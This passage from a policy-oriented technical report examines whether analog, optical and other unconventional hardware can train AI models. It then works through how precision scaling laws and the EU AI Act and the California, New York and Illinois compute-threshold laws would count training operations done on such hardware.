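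In Residual Learning, the second array learns P, the correction that the main weight W still needs, divided by a fixed constant γ. The network runs on W + γP. If the best weight is 0.8, W is 0.6 and γ is 0.5, then P should be 0.4. As W approaches 0.8, P approaches 0. Engineers shift the second array's symmetry point to 0, so the bias disappears as W reaches the best weight. An improved version adds a digital buffer to filter out reading noise.

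Wu and colleagues used simulated arrays to fine-tune networks from the ResNet family on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes.

| Network and data | Digital training | Uncorrected analog | Tiki-Taka, version 2 | Residual Learning, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 81.1% | 69.0% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 84.0% | 79.9% | 82.8% | 83.9% |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 96.6% | 94.4% | 96.6% | 96.6% |

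The new method improves on Tiki-Taka by about a percentage point on the harder dataset and makes no real difference on the easier one. Fine-tuning also starts from a pretrained network, so these results don't show that analog arrays could train ResNet-50 from scratch. *In-memory Training on Analog Devices with Limited Conductance States via Multi-tile Residual Learning* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to cells with few states by using several arrays.

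In *Tackling the AI energy problem*, a radio report on work by the same three institutions, Simon describes "an analog version" of backpropagation and says analog in-memory computing could reduce power consumption by a factor of 1,000. The description matches Residual Learning, but the factor of 1,000 refers to analog in-memory hardware in general. The ResNet simulations tested accuracy and did not measure energy use.

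### How quickly training wears out a cell

Writing gradually wears out many types of memory cell. Rasch and colleagues include endurance among the properties that limit which materials suit training. The number of writes depends heavily on the training algorithm.

Tiki-Taka's gradient array can receive pulses after every token. The European Commission's example of a training run uses 3.3 trillion tokens. If a cell received a pulse for only one token in 100, it would receive 33 billion pulses over that run. If it lasted for a billion pulses, it would wear out after 3% of the run, and the operator would need to replace the arrays more than 30 times.

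A machine can write to its analog cells much less often if it first adds up the weight changes digitally. If it updates the weights once every 4 million tokens, the same run has 825,000 updates. Each write may take up to 30 pulses, as on IBM's 64-core chip, so a cell receives at most about 25 million pulses, or 2.5% of its assumed lifetime. So endurance need not rule out training on analog hardware, but writing less often means doing more of the work digitally.

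### Leaving part of the work to digital chips

In mixed schemes, a digital processor keeps a precise copy of every weight and rewrites a cell only when the copy has changed enough. If each update changes a weight by 0.05 and the cell moves in steps of one-third, the processor rewrites the cell about once every seven updates. The arrays still do the forward and backward products, but the digital processor does the multiplications for the update, which are a third of the operations. Even if the arrays used no energy, the matrix arithmetic would be at most three times more efficient.

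*In Situ Quantization with Memory‐Transistor Transfer Unit Based on Electrochemical Random‐Access Memory* describes a system that keeps 1-bit weights in resistive memory and precise weights on a digital processor. For inference, it used about 200 times less energy than conventional digital systems, but storing the weights in two places limited its efficiency in training.

Physics-aware training leaves even more to the digital computer. *Deep physical neural networks enabled by a backpropagation algorithm for arbitrary physical systems* (Wright, Onodera and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated it on an optical, a mechanical and an electrical system. The physical device does the forward pass, and a digital model of it does the backward pass. If the device outputs 16.8 where its model predicts 17, training uses the measured 16.8 to calculate the error and uses the model only to estimate how each setting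 affected that error. The estimates don't have to be exact, as long as they point in roughly the right direction.

This is useful for training devices that nobody can model perfectly. *Training of Physical Neural Networks* (Momeni, Rahmani et al., 2024), the preprint of a review later published in *Nature*, mentions a complex device with 10,000 parameters trained this way. But the forward pass is only a third of the operations, so moving it to a device that used no energy would make training at most 1.5 times more efficient. The saving would be smaller if the digital model needs more computation than an ordinary network layer.

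### Equilibrium propagation

Some physical systems can learn without a digital backward pass. Equilibrium propagation can train systems that settle into a state of minimum energy, such as networks of resistors or coupled oscillators. The system settles once with only the input applied, and again with its output nudged slightly towards the correct answer. The difference between the two states shows how to change each weight.

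A system with one weight w, an input x, an output s and energy ½s² − wxs settles at s = wx, so a weight of 2 and an input of 3 give 6. If the correct answer is 5, a nudge of strength 0.1 moves the output to 5.91. Multiplying this shift by the input and dividing by the strength of the nudge gives −2.7, close to the exact value of −3. A nudge of 0.01 gives a more accurate −2.97 but moves the output by only one part in 600. Detecting that shift takes more than 9 bits of effective precision, so a noisy device may need the stronger nudge, which gives a less accurate gradient.

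The system also has to compare two states that don't exist at the same time. In one version described by Momeni and colleagues, a machine from D-Wave, a quantum-computing company, learned MNIST as accurately as software. It relied on external memory to store the states, as did a version on resistive arrays. Other prototypes avoid this by using two copies of the network. The method has also trained convolutional networks on shrunken ImageNet images, but only in simulation. Momeni and colleagues write that training through physical dynamics could use 10,000 times less energy than training on GPUs. They add that equilibrium propagation must work without digital processing or external memory to achieve its energy savings.

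### A billion parameters with help from light

The largest models in these experiments were a language model with 1.07 billion parameters, trained on film dialogue, and a simpler, fully connected network with 1.3 billion, trained on climate projections. In *Streamlined optical training of large-scale modern deep learning architectures with direct feedback alignment*, Wang, Müller and colleagues (2024) ran both models on digital chips and used an optical device to help train them. They called this scale a record for unconventional hardware.

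Direct feedback alignment simplifies the backward pass. It multiplies the final error by fixed random numbers and sends the results to all the layers at once, instead of passing the error back one layer at a time. The forward weights gradually adjust so that this random feedback becomes useful. The random multiplication is easy to do with light, because a material that scatters a laser beam in all directions mixes the inputs at random.

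Wang and colleagues' device handles up to a million inputs and two million outputs, 340 times per second. It draws under 30 W, or about 40 fJ per multiply-accumulate operation, compared with 100 fJ for Rubin at 4 bits. But each input can only be −1, 0 or 1, and the scattering material can't store trained weights.

The language model used only a small part of this capacity. Each projection had about 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, equivalent to about 2 million digital operations, while training the whole model takes about 6.4 billion operations per token. The optics therefore performed about 0.03% of the operations, or around 1% if 30 blocks of the model each needed a separate projection. Training took about 20 hours, compared with 2 hours for ordinary backpropagation, and the model's text was well below the state of the art.

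The optical method did better with larger layers. In a timing test on a network with 96 layers of 3,080 neurons, the largest size tested, it took 13.09 milliseconds per example, about 2% less than the 13.39 for backpropagation. A vision model for climate projections, with 134 million parameters, came close to the best comparable model. These results support the claim that optical feedback could help very wide networks, but the gain in speed was small.

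### The gap to frontier training

| Method | Notable test | What the unconventional hardware did |
|---|---|---|
| AGAD | Reproducing a set of target weights | Stored and updated the weights |
| Residual Learning | Fine-tuning ResNet-50 on small pictures | Nothing, as the arrays were simulated |
| Physics-aware training | Device with 10,000 parameters | Forward pass |
| Equilibrium propagation | MNIST on a D-Wave machine | Settled into the states to compare |
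| Optical feedback | Language model with 1.07 billion parameters | Projected the error |

Wang and colleagues trained their language model on two passes through 1.2 million tokens, or 1.5 × 10¹⁶ operations by the 6·P·D rule. The model processed the text in windows of 24 tokens, and if these overlapped so that it processed every token 24 times per pass, the total was about 3.7 × 10¹⁷. Even with all the digital work included, the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ is between 27 million and 650 million times higher.

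Experiments that keep the weights in analog memory are much further behind. Wu and colleagues cite a 2015 experiment with 165,000 connections in phase-change memory. Training a network of that size for 20 passes through MNIST's 60,000 pictures takes about 1.2 × 10¹² operations, 13 orders of magnitude less than the threshold. Newer memory types have started with even smaller arrays. *Electrochemical random-access memory*, a review of cells that store weights by moving ions, reports arrays from 2 by 2 to 32 by 32.

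*Training of physical neural networks* (Momeni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025), the final version of the *Nature* review, concludes that no method has yet been shown to train large models as well as backpropagation does on digital hardware. High accuracy on a small network is weak evidence of when this gap might close. HPCwire's *IBM demonstrates deep neural network training with analog memory devices* (2018) already reported accuracy equal to that of a GPU-based system.

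### Running models as part of training

Analog hardware could contribute to training much sooner by doing only inference. In reinforcement learning, a language model writes answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the better answers more likely. Developers also use existing models to write synthetic data for new ones. Both methods require a lot of inference, and laws differ on whether it counts toward a compute threshold.

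Generating a token takes 2 operations per parameter, and training on it takes 6. If a model generates k tokens for every token used in training, inference accounts for this share of the operations:

2k / (2k + 6) = k / (k + 3)

Inference takes 25% of the operations when the developer generates one token per training token, 50% with three, and 77% with ten. Developers may generate more tokens than they use because some answers are wrong, or because every answer to a question gets the same score and there is nothing to learn from comparing them. For synthetic data, the share also depends on the size of the model that generates the text. If that model has ten times as many parameters as the model being trained, inference takes 77% of the operations even when the developer keeps every token.

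These shares apply only to the stages that use generated text. If reinforcement learning makes up 20% of a run's operations and half of that is inference, analog chips could perform 10% of the run's operations. Those operations could account for a larger share of the energy, because GPUs are inefficient at generating text one token at a time.

Generating synthetic data suits analog hardware better than reinforcement learning does. The model's weights stay fixed, so the operator has to write them into the arrays only once. In reinforcement learning, the weights change with every update, and rewriting them all could cancel much of the hardware's advantage. Low-rank adaptation could help because it leaves the weights in the arrays unchanged.

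Analog noise also makes reinforcement learning less exact. Training uses the probability the model gave each word it generated, and a noisy array produces slightly different probabilities from the digital copy being trained. With synthetic data, developers can discard the answers that noise has spoiled, but they may then have to generate many more. In Feng and colleagues' flash-memory test, Llama-3-8B solved 51.2% of the mathematics problems instead of 74.8%, so a developer who kept only correct answers would have to generate about 46% more answers to end up with the same number.

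## How new hardware changes what a unit of training compute buys

Analog hardware cannot yet train large models. If it could, a compute threshold would still work as long as the number of operations used in training remained a fair sign of a model's capability. That would depend on which of three steps the hardware changed: buying chips and electricity, using them to perform operations, or using those operations to train a capable model.

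Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, write the chain as two functions:

b = f_h(i) and p = f_a(b)

The hardware determines how many operations an investment buys, and the algorithm determines how much performance those operations produce. Training thresholds apply to the number of operations, rather than to the investment or the performance. Hardware that needs less energy per operation changes only how many operations an investment buys. Noisy hardware also changes how much performance those operations produce, because each one contributes less to the result. If hardware needs its own algorithm, someone would have to measure the relationship between operations and performance from scratch.

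Hooker (2024), the best-known critic of compute thresholds, grants in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that FLOP counts have the attraction of staying the same whatever hardware a developer uses. This holds when new hardware only makes each operation cheaper. But noisy hardware can perform the same number of operations as a GPU and produce a worse model, and a network of oscillators has no fixed operation count.

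### Cheaper operations of the same kind

In a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP on Nvidia H100s at 40% utilisation, each chip draws about 1.4 kW, twice its own power rating, including its share of the servers, network and cooling.

- Useful speed per chip: 989 trillion × 0.4 ≈ 396 trillion FLOP/s
- Chip time: 10²⁶ ÷ 396 trillion ≈ 2.5 × 10¹¹ seconds, or 70 million hours
- Energy: 70 million hours × 1.4 kW ≈ 98 GWh
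- Average power over 100 days: 98 GWh ÷ 2,400 hours ≈ 41 MW

Hardware ten times as efficient would need about 4 MW for the same run. The table repeats the calculation for Rubin, using its whole-site figure of 2.5 kW per GPU.

| Chip and number format | Chip-hours | Chips for 100 days | Energy | Average power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 70 million | 29,000 | 98 GWh | 41 MW |
| Rubin, 16-bit | 17 million | 7,200 | 43 GWh | 18 MW |
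| Rubin, 8-bit | 4.0 million | 1,700 | 9.9 GWh | 4.1 MW |
| Rubin, 4-bit | 2.0 million | 830 | 5.0 GWh | 2.1 MW |

So a digital chip has already delivered the tenfold gain, at least on paper, for developers who can train with 8-bit numbers. The real gain is probably smaller, because runs at lower precision often reach a smaller share of the chip's peak speed. An analog chip ten times as efficient as Rubin at 8 bits would cut the run's power draw to about 0.4 MW, making the site much harder to notice from its power use.

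Saving energy does not save much money, though. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) assumes that an H100 rents for $1.80 an hour. At that price, 70 million chip-hours cost about $126 million. (The paper's own figure for 10²⁶ operations is $70 million, which implies a utilisation of over 70%.) If electricity costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, 98 GWh costs $7.8 million, or 6% of the bill. A chip that used a tenth of the energy but cost as much to buy would make the run less than 6% cheaper. It would help a developer who has money but can't get a large power connection. Developers with less money would need cheaper hardware, and analog arrays that keep every weight on the chip need a lot of silicon.

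### Who gains from cheaper operations

If operations become cheaper, Pilz and colleagues expect two effects. The access effect lets more developers reach a given level of performance, and the performance effect lets each developer reach a higher level for the same money. Pilz and colleagues adapted both effects from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020), which described them for training data rather than compute.

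Suppose three developers can afford 10²⁶, 10²⁵ and 10²⁴ operations, and the price per operation falls to a tenth. They can now afford 10²⁷, 10²⁶ and 10²⁵. Two developers can reach 10²⁶, where only one could before, but the leader can still afford ten times as many operations as the next. Pilz and colleagues conclude that the largest investors will usually discover new capabilities first, including dangerous ones, and that others will follow as costs fall. Oversight of the largest investors therefore addresses the most severe risks "at least for a time".

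The number of models a regulator would have to oversee could rise quickly. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP and 81 above 10²⁶ by the end of 2028. If every developer could suddenly buy ten times as many operations for the same money, all 165 would pass 10²⁶, about twice the number forecast.

The leaders' advantage can also shrink. Pilz and colleagues point to tasks with a performance ceiling, such as reading handwritten digits, where programs passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s and more compute has helped little since. But leaders have tended to spend more as prices fell, which widens the gap.

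The basic model assumes that everyone can get the new hardware. Pilz and colleagues relax this assumption, noting that Google, Meta and Amazon design their own chips and that their internal teams probably pay less and get access earlier than outside customers. If only the leader in the example gets the tenfold gain, it moves to 10²⁷ while its closest rival stays at 10²⁵. The gap grows from 10-fold to 100-fold, and access does not widen. A regulator would not have more companies to watch, but fewer outsiders could reproduce or check what the leader built.

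A regulator would have more trouble if the gain went only to the middle developer instead, perhaps a state that can't buy GPUs. That developer's training compute would rise from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶, matching the leader's. An observer who estimated its compute from its budget and ordinary chip prices would get a figure ten times too low.

Analog hardware seems more likely than GPUs to spread unevenly, because buyers also need research expertise to use it. Models may need retraining to tolerate its errors, and training on it needs special algorithms such as Tiki-Taka. Companies with large research teams can do that work. Published methods that avoid retraining would let more companies benefit.

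### Noisy operations and effective parameters

A widely used scaling law, from Hoffmann and colleagues' 2022 work on a model called Chinchilla, predicts a language model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token:

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of parameters (P in the earlier formula for training compute), D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants fitted to experiments. More parameters shrink the first term and more data shrinks the second. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data.

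Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, trained 465 language models at precisions from 3 to 16 bits and found that lower precision acts like a loss of parameters. They replace N with an effective number:

N_eff = N · (1 − e^(−P_w/γ_w)) · (1 − e^(−P_a/γ_a)) · (1 − e^(−P_kv/γ_kv))

Here P is a number of bits, and the three factors cover the weights, the activations (the signals between layers) and the keys and values used in attention. Each factor approaches 1 as the bits increase, so the first few bits matter most. The γ constants measure how sensitive each part is to low precision. Kumar and colleagues also fitted an offset to each exponent. They omit the offsets from the formula for readability, but the numbers below include them.

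With their constants, a model at 8 bits performs like a full-precision model with about 83% as many parameters, and a model at 4 bits performs like one with 19% as many. A model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens would have a loss of 3.05 at full precision, 3.06 at 8 bits and 3.24 at 4 bits. A full-precision model with 190 million parameters would match the 4-bit loss on the same data.

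This gives a conversion rate for operations. Kumar and colleagues used the same exponent for parameters and data, so the best achievable loss depends only on the product of effective parameters and data (N_eff × D), provided the developer rebalances the two.

| Precision | What 10²⁶ counted operations are worth at full precision | Power for Rubin to match 10²⁶ full-precision operations in 100 days |
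|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 9.9 × 10²⁵ | 18 MW |
| 8-bit | 8.3 × 10²⁵ | 5 MW |
| 4-bit | 1.9 × 10²⁵ | 11 MW |

On this estimate, 4-bit training uses half as much energy per operation as 8-bit training, but more than twice as much to train an equally good model. Kumar and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with their own cost model, which favors 7 to 8 bits. If an analog chip used a tenth of Rubin's energy per 8-bit operation but was only precise to 4 bits, the same discount would shrink its tenfold advantage to about 2.3-fold.

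If a threshold counts every operation equally, a developer who trains with noisy operations reaches it with a weaker model than one who trains at 16 bits. Noisy operations therefore don't help developers avoid the threshold, and the rule covers too many models rather than too few.

With the law's exponents, ten times the compute cuts the reducible part of the loss (everything except E) by about 44%. If every developer gets this tenfold gain, the leader still has ten times as much compute as the others, but the difference in loss between them shrinks by the same 44%. Models with similar losses can still differ greatly in what they can do.

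### How firm the discount is

The numbers come from small models, with at most 1.7 billion parameters and 26 billion training tokens. Kumar and colleagues simulated the rounding on H100s, and in the runs used to fit the scaling law they applied it only to the forward pass. They emphasize the shape of the curve more than the constants, and expect that changes to model design can close much of the gap at low precision.

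Later work supports both points. *QuEST* (2025) keeps the multiplier on the parameter count but describes a training method that stays stable even with 1-bit weights and activations. In its tests, the best precision was around 4 bits instead of 7 or 8. *1-Bit Wonder* (2026), which lowers the precision of the weights alone, also uses an effective parameter count that levels off as bits increase. The 19% figure for 4-bit operations is therefore best read as a result for one training method, and better methods have probably raised it. *Scaling Laws for Precision in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) begins to build a theory for a much simpler model and calls the present understanding of low-precision scaling "predominantly empirical".

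Analog noise can be put on the same scale by finding the rounding that causes an equally large error. Rounding to 4 bits gives a typical error of 1.8% of the full range, and rounding to 8 bits gives 0.11%. An analog device whose readings scatter by 1.8% of the full range would get the 4-bit discount. Kumar and colleagues interpret low precision as noise, and found that models tolerate rounding after training better if they were trained with similar rounding. Noise-aware training for analog chips relies on the same effect.

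But the comparison works only for some analog errors. The rounding in these experiments affects the numbers that go into a multiplication, while an analog array adds much of its error when a converter reads the sum. The law has no term for this readout error, or for errors that always push in the same direction, such as a memory cell's pull towards its symmetry point. Adding parameters doesn't fix these one-directional errors. A developer would have to train a series of models on the device, or on a faithful simulation of it, to find the device's discount.

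Noise has a different effect on a model that is trained digitally and then moved to analog hardware. Kumar and colleagues found that rounding the weights after training does more damage the longer the model has trained. In their fit, ten times the data makes the damage about three times as large. Past some point, further training makes the rounded model worse, even though it adds to the operation count. They put Llama-3-8B at about 2,000 training tokens per parameter, a hundred times the usual optimum. This may have contributed to the model's large accuracy loss in Feng and colleagues' flash-memory test, along with the word-by-word writing that Feng and colleagues blamed.

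### A different algorithm

A spiking, energy-based or oscillator model may not follow the Chinchilla scaling law. To find its scaling law, researchers would have to train many such models over a wide range of sizes, measure them on the same task and count their compute in a consistent unit.

The public evidence on oscillators comes from a few image generators. Un-0's score was about 20% better with 4,096 oscillators than with 1,024, which took 16 times as many couplings if every oscillator can influence every other. Two data points can't show whether that rate would continue. The score also measures the quality of small images that a conventional decoder helps produce, so it isn't evidence of how well oscillators would handle language.

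Energy-based training has a similar gap, since the simulated image networks trained with equilibrium propagation are very different from a series of language models. Spiking networks have no agreed unit of compute, so it is also unclear what the horizontal axis of a scaling plot should measure.

Hooker argues that a new architecture can make any existing threshold irrelevant, and that predictions based on pre-2012 designs would have failed once deep convolutional networks arrived. In one of her examples, the hardware changed too. Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores to recognise cats in 2012, and a paper a year later solved the same task with two cores and four GPUs. Hooker expects the next large gain in efficiency to need a design quite different from today's networks, but she doesn't name one. Hardware that suits an unusual algorithm also doesn't make the algorithm good.

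The US government has already set a compute threshold for biological models without a scaling law to base it on. A 2023 executive order, since revoked, required reporting above 10²⁶ operations in general, but above 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Hooker notes that a protein model soon exceeded the lower threshold sixfold without any clear increase in risk. Heim and Koessler were unsure whether a biological threshold made sense, because there was little research on scaling in that field. The same doubt would apply to a special threshold for oscillator or spiking models.

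### Compared with algorithmic progress

On ordinary chips, the capability that a given number of operations can produce already changes every year. Pilz and colleagues cite a finding that the compute needed for a given accuracy in image recognition halved every nine months between 2012 and 2022. That is a factor of 2.5 a year, or about 100 in five years. If the same rate held for language models over the next five years, 10²⁶ operations would then achieve what 10²⁸ achieve now.

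At that rate, the 8-bit discount is equivalent to losing two and a half months of algorithmic progress, and Kumar's 4-bit discount to losing 21 months. Noise is therefore a smaller problem for a compute threshold than a few years of better software, and it has the opposite effect, since it reduces the capability gained from each unit of compute.

Making operations cheaper doesn't change how much performance each one yields, so the effect is better compared with the falling cost of training. The number of operations a dollar buys on machine-learning GPUs has doubled about every 2.1 years, according to an estimate that Heim and Koessler cite. Together with the algorithmic gains, this cuts the cost of reaching a given performance by a factor of about 3.5 each year, or ten in 22 months. GPT-3 is one case that roughly fits this pace. It cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years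 later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price. At this pace, a sudden tenfold fall in hardware costs would bring cost reductions that were going to happen anyway forward by a little under two years.

*Data-Centric AI Governance* (Gupta, Walker and colleagues, 2024) gives another example of progress. In less than a year, the accuracy of image classifiers rose from 81.8% to 84.4% while their operation count fell by 42%, from 17.6 billion to 10.2 billion. Training takes far more than 17.6 billion operations, so these figures must refer to processing a single image. Training compute would fall by as much only if the number of training steps stayed the same.

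### The dispute over compute thresholds

Hooker thinks these changes make fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She points out that the best score on a public leaderboard among models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years, and that Llama-3 8B easily beats Falcon 180B. She also argues that scaling laws predict loss much better than they predict specific abilities, and that no government has justified its choice of 10²⁵ or 10²⁶. She would prefer thresholds that move with each year's models and include measures besides compute. *The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy paper from Cohere, the AI company where Hooker led a research lab, also recommends thresholds that change over time.

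Part of this evidence concerns model size, not training compute. Llama-3 8B has 22 times fewer parameters than Falcon 180B, but it trained on far more data per parameter. At 2,000 tokens per parameter, its training took about 7.7 × 10²³ operations. Gupta and colleagues list Falcon's training at 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations, only five times as much. Algorithms and data clearly improved between the two models, but by much less than one would infer from the parameter counts.

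Heim and Koessler accept that training compute is a "very crude proxy" for risk. Compute correlates only loosely with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk. They defend thresholds as a first filter for choosing which models to test more closely, and would base the developer's obligations on those tests. They add that a developer can easily adjust a benchmark score but, with the same algorithm, can't cut training compute without making the model worse. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues more simply that the leading language models have consistently been the ones trained with the most compute.

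These replies are strong when the goal is to find the first model with a new dangerous ability. They are weaker once the ability is known, because later developers can reach it with fewer operations and stay below the threshold. As new hardware makes operations cheaper, a fixed threshold covers more developers, which is a reason to raise it. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, because they make models below the threshold more capable.

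A new kind of hardware could undermine the replies. Heim and Koessler say that compute would become a less useful measure if something replaced deep learning, though they expect any such change to be gradual. A gradual change is plausible if the new method spreads through open research, but less certain if one developer owns both the algorithm and the only hardware that runs it well, because outsiders would have no earlier models from which to predict it.

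Analog hardware could affect the relation between training compute and capability sooner through inference. A model can often give better answers if it generates more text before answering or tries a problem many times, and neither adds to its training compute. In 2024, Heim and Koessler thought that improvements after training were unlikely to make up for several generations of compute scaling, but *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that extra inference might lift a model from below a training threshold to the capability level of models above it. The gains have limits, since a model as capable as GPT-4 might not be able to make good use of 100,000 times its normal inference compute.

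If analog chips made inference ten times cheaper, users could give the same model ten times as many attempts for the same money. The model's measured training compute would not change, even if it had been trained entirely on GPUs.

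## How training-compute laws would count a run on analog hardware

A developer who trained a large model on analog arrays would have to decide how much of the work counts towards the legal thresholds. Suppose the model has 1 trillion parameters and is trained on 17 trillion tokens, which takes 1.02 × 10²⁶ digital-equivalent operations by the 6·P·D rule. Analog arrays do 97% of this work, including the weight updates, and digital circuits do the rest. No existing machine could do this, but the example shows where the wording of each law matters.

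A literal count includes only the operations in the digital circuits. An equivalent count includes the analog work too.

- Literal count: 3% of 1.02 × 10²⁶ ≈ 3 × 10²⁴
- Equivalent count: 1.02 × 10²⁶

| Law | Threshold | Unit in the text | Literal count | Equivalent count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | More than 10²⁵ | "floating point operations" | Below | Ten times above |
| California, SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ | "integer or floating-point operations" | Below | Just above |
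| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | More than 10²⁶ | The same | Below | Just above |
| Illinois, SB 315 (from 1 January 2027) | More than 10²⁶ | The same | Below | Just above |

In the EU, the choice of counting method matters for this run only if the arrays do more than 90% of the operations. In the mixed schemes where a digital processor calculates the weight updates, that processor does a third of the operations, or 3.4 × 10²⁵, which exceeds the EU threshold even on a literal count. The state thresholds are ten times higher, so moving 2% of the run to analog hardware would bring its literal count below 10²⁶. If the arrays did 97% of the operations, runs of up to 3.3 × 10²⁶ operations in the EU and 3.3 × 10²⁷ in the three states would stay below the thresholds on a literal count.

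### The EU definition

Article 51 of the EU AI Act creates a presumption that a model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models, based on "the cumulative amount of computation used for its training measured in floating point operations". Article 3 defines such an operation as any "mathematical operation or assignment" that uses floating-point numbers. It describes these as a subset of the real numbers that computers "typically" represent by an integer and an exponent. In decimal form, for example, 6.25 is 625 × 10⁻².

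A developer could argue that an analog array contains no floating-point numbers. When currents of 6, 5 and 6 units add on a wire, nothing in the circuit stores an integer or an exponent. On this view, only the 3% of the run done digitally would count.

The wording better supports the equivalent count. The definition concerns numbers, and a number belongs to the same subset of the real numbers whether a device represents it by bits or by currents. The word "typically" also leaves room for other representations. Article 51 refers to an amount of computation *measured in* floating-point operations, which suggests a unit that could apply even to hardware that performs no such operations, much as horsepower applies to engines.

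Nobody applies the definition literally to GPUs either. It counts every assignment, meaning each time a value is stored, and a training run involves an enormous number of these. The Commission nevertheless accepts the 6·P·D formula, which counts only multiplications and additions, so it already relies on a conventional measure of the work.

The definition leaves the size of an operation open. One pass through a 512-by-512 array could count as a single "mathematical operation" or as 524,288 of them. If each pass counted once, all the analog work in the example would add only about 2 × 10²⁰ operations. An equivalent count avoids this ambiguity by counting the operations in the same calculation done digitally. This is easy for a matrix product because engineers agree on the formula.

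Other designs have no such obvious reference. Harned's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* mentions a digital language model that works without matrix multiplication and might greatly reduce training costs if it can be scaled up. If every weight is −1, 0 or 1, a circuit only has to add, subtract or skip each input, so it does at most half the operations that the usual formula assumes. Officials would have to decide whether to count multiplications that the network never needed. Operations would be even harder to count for oscillators, because the count depends on which simulation is chosen.

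### The Commission's counting rules

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the source of the compute formulas described earlier, also explain which compute to count. Recital 111 of the Act includes computation for activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment". The Commission concludes that developers should generally "account for all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities".

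Analog multiplications contribute to a model's capabilities just as digital ones do, so this rule is the strongest official support for counting them as the equivalent digital operations. But applying it to analog hardware is an inference, because the Commission's annex on estimating compute refers to "GPUs or other hardware units" without mentioning analog devices.

The Commission's two estimation methods could produce different results for the example. The architecture-based method (6·P·D) gives 1.02 × 10²⁶. The hardware-based result depends on how the manufacturer rates the arrays' peak speed. It should be about the same if the manufacturer counts digital-equivalent operations, as IBM did for its 64-core chip, but it is 3 × 10²⁴ if the rating covers only the digital circuits.

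Developers may use either method, or another one, but they must document their assumptions and aim for an estimate accurate to within 30%. The two results differ by a factor of 33, so the 30% margin doesn't justify choosing the lower one.

The guidelines do not bind developers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and it has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. A developer who reported the literal count would be relying on the court to reject the Commission's general rule.

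The Commission can also amend the thresholds and add indicators under Article 51(3). The reasons listed there, as quoted by Harned, include "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency". This power covers the number 10²⁵ but probably not the definition of a floating-point operation, which is in a different article.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* amended the EU AI Act in July 2026. The changes to Article 3 reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, from the website EU Artificial Intelligence Act, concern safety components and company sizes.

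### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 covers a "frontier model", a broadly capable model whose training took a "quantity of computing power" above 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations", according to the copy in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The same wording appears in the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote the state's RAISE Act, and in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

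New York's governor signed the rewritten RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that Illinois's enacted law kept the 10²⁶ threshold.

The phrase "quantity of computing power" supports an equivalent count, because it treats operations as a measure of something broader. The word "integer" also supports it. IBM's 64-core chip takes in and returns 8-bit numbers, so anyone who looks only at its inputs and outputs sees an integer matrix multiplication. The integer argument is weaker for Microsoft's optical machine, which keeps its signal analog for many round trips before converting it back to bits.

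The purpose of the California law also supports counting analog training runs. The legislature wanted to monitor "the very most advanced artificial intelligence systems" without burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. Exempting a leading developer because it trained on different hardware would serve neither aim.

The history of the bills gives the literal reading some support, because a developer could argue that lawmakers knew how to write a broader rule and chose a narrower one. New York's original RAISE Act referred to "computational operations (e.g., integer or floating‑point operations)", according to Falcon Rappaport & Berkman's *New York’s RAISE Act Is Now Law*. The "e.g." made integer and floating-point operations examples, so an analog multiplication could have counted too. A separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly also treats the two kinds as examples, with the phrase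 "computational operations, such as".

This argument is reasonable but not strong. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final text conforms to California's definition, which suggests that New York wanted the two laws to match rather than to exclude analog hardware. An equivalent count is therefore probably the better reading in all three states, though it is less certain than in the EU. The state definitions don't explain how to count operations, so this conclusion rests on their wording and purpose, not on official guidance.

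New York could decide how to count analog work without a new statute. Its law creates an office in the Department of Financial Services that can adopt rules "to implement the provisions of this article as needed". That power would arguably cover a counting rule, but it would not cover a new threshold. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year from January 2027, but the legislature would have to adopt them. The department must consider whether outsiders could verify that a model is covered and whether developers could know this before training begins.

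### Cost tests and the revoked federal order

The original RAISE Act also required a compute cost of more than $100 million. At the H100 rental price used earlier, the example run would cost about $129 million, so hardware a quarter cheaper would have brought it below the threshold. The broader wording would have counted the analog operations, but the run could still have been exempt because of its cost.

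California's vetoed SB 1047 had a similar test. It used the average market price of cloud computing, according to a California State Assembly analysis. That price would be hard to establish for a machine that only one company owned.

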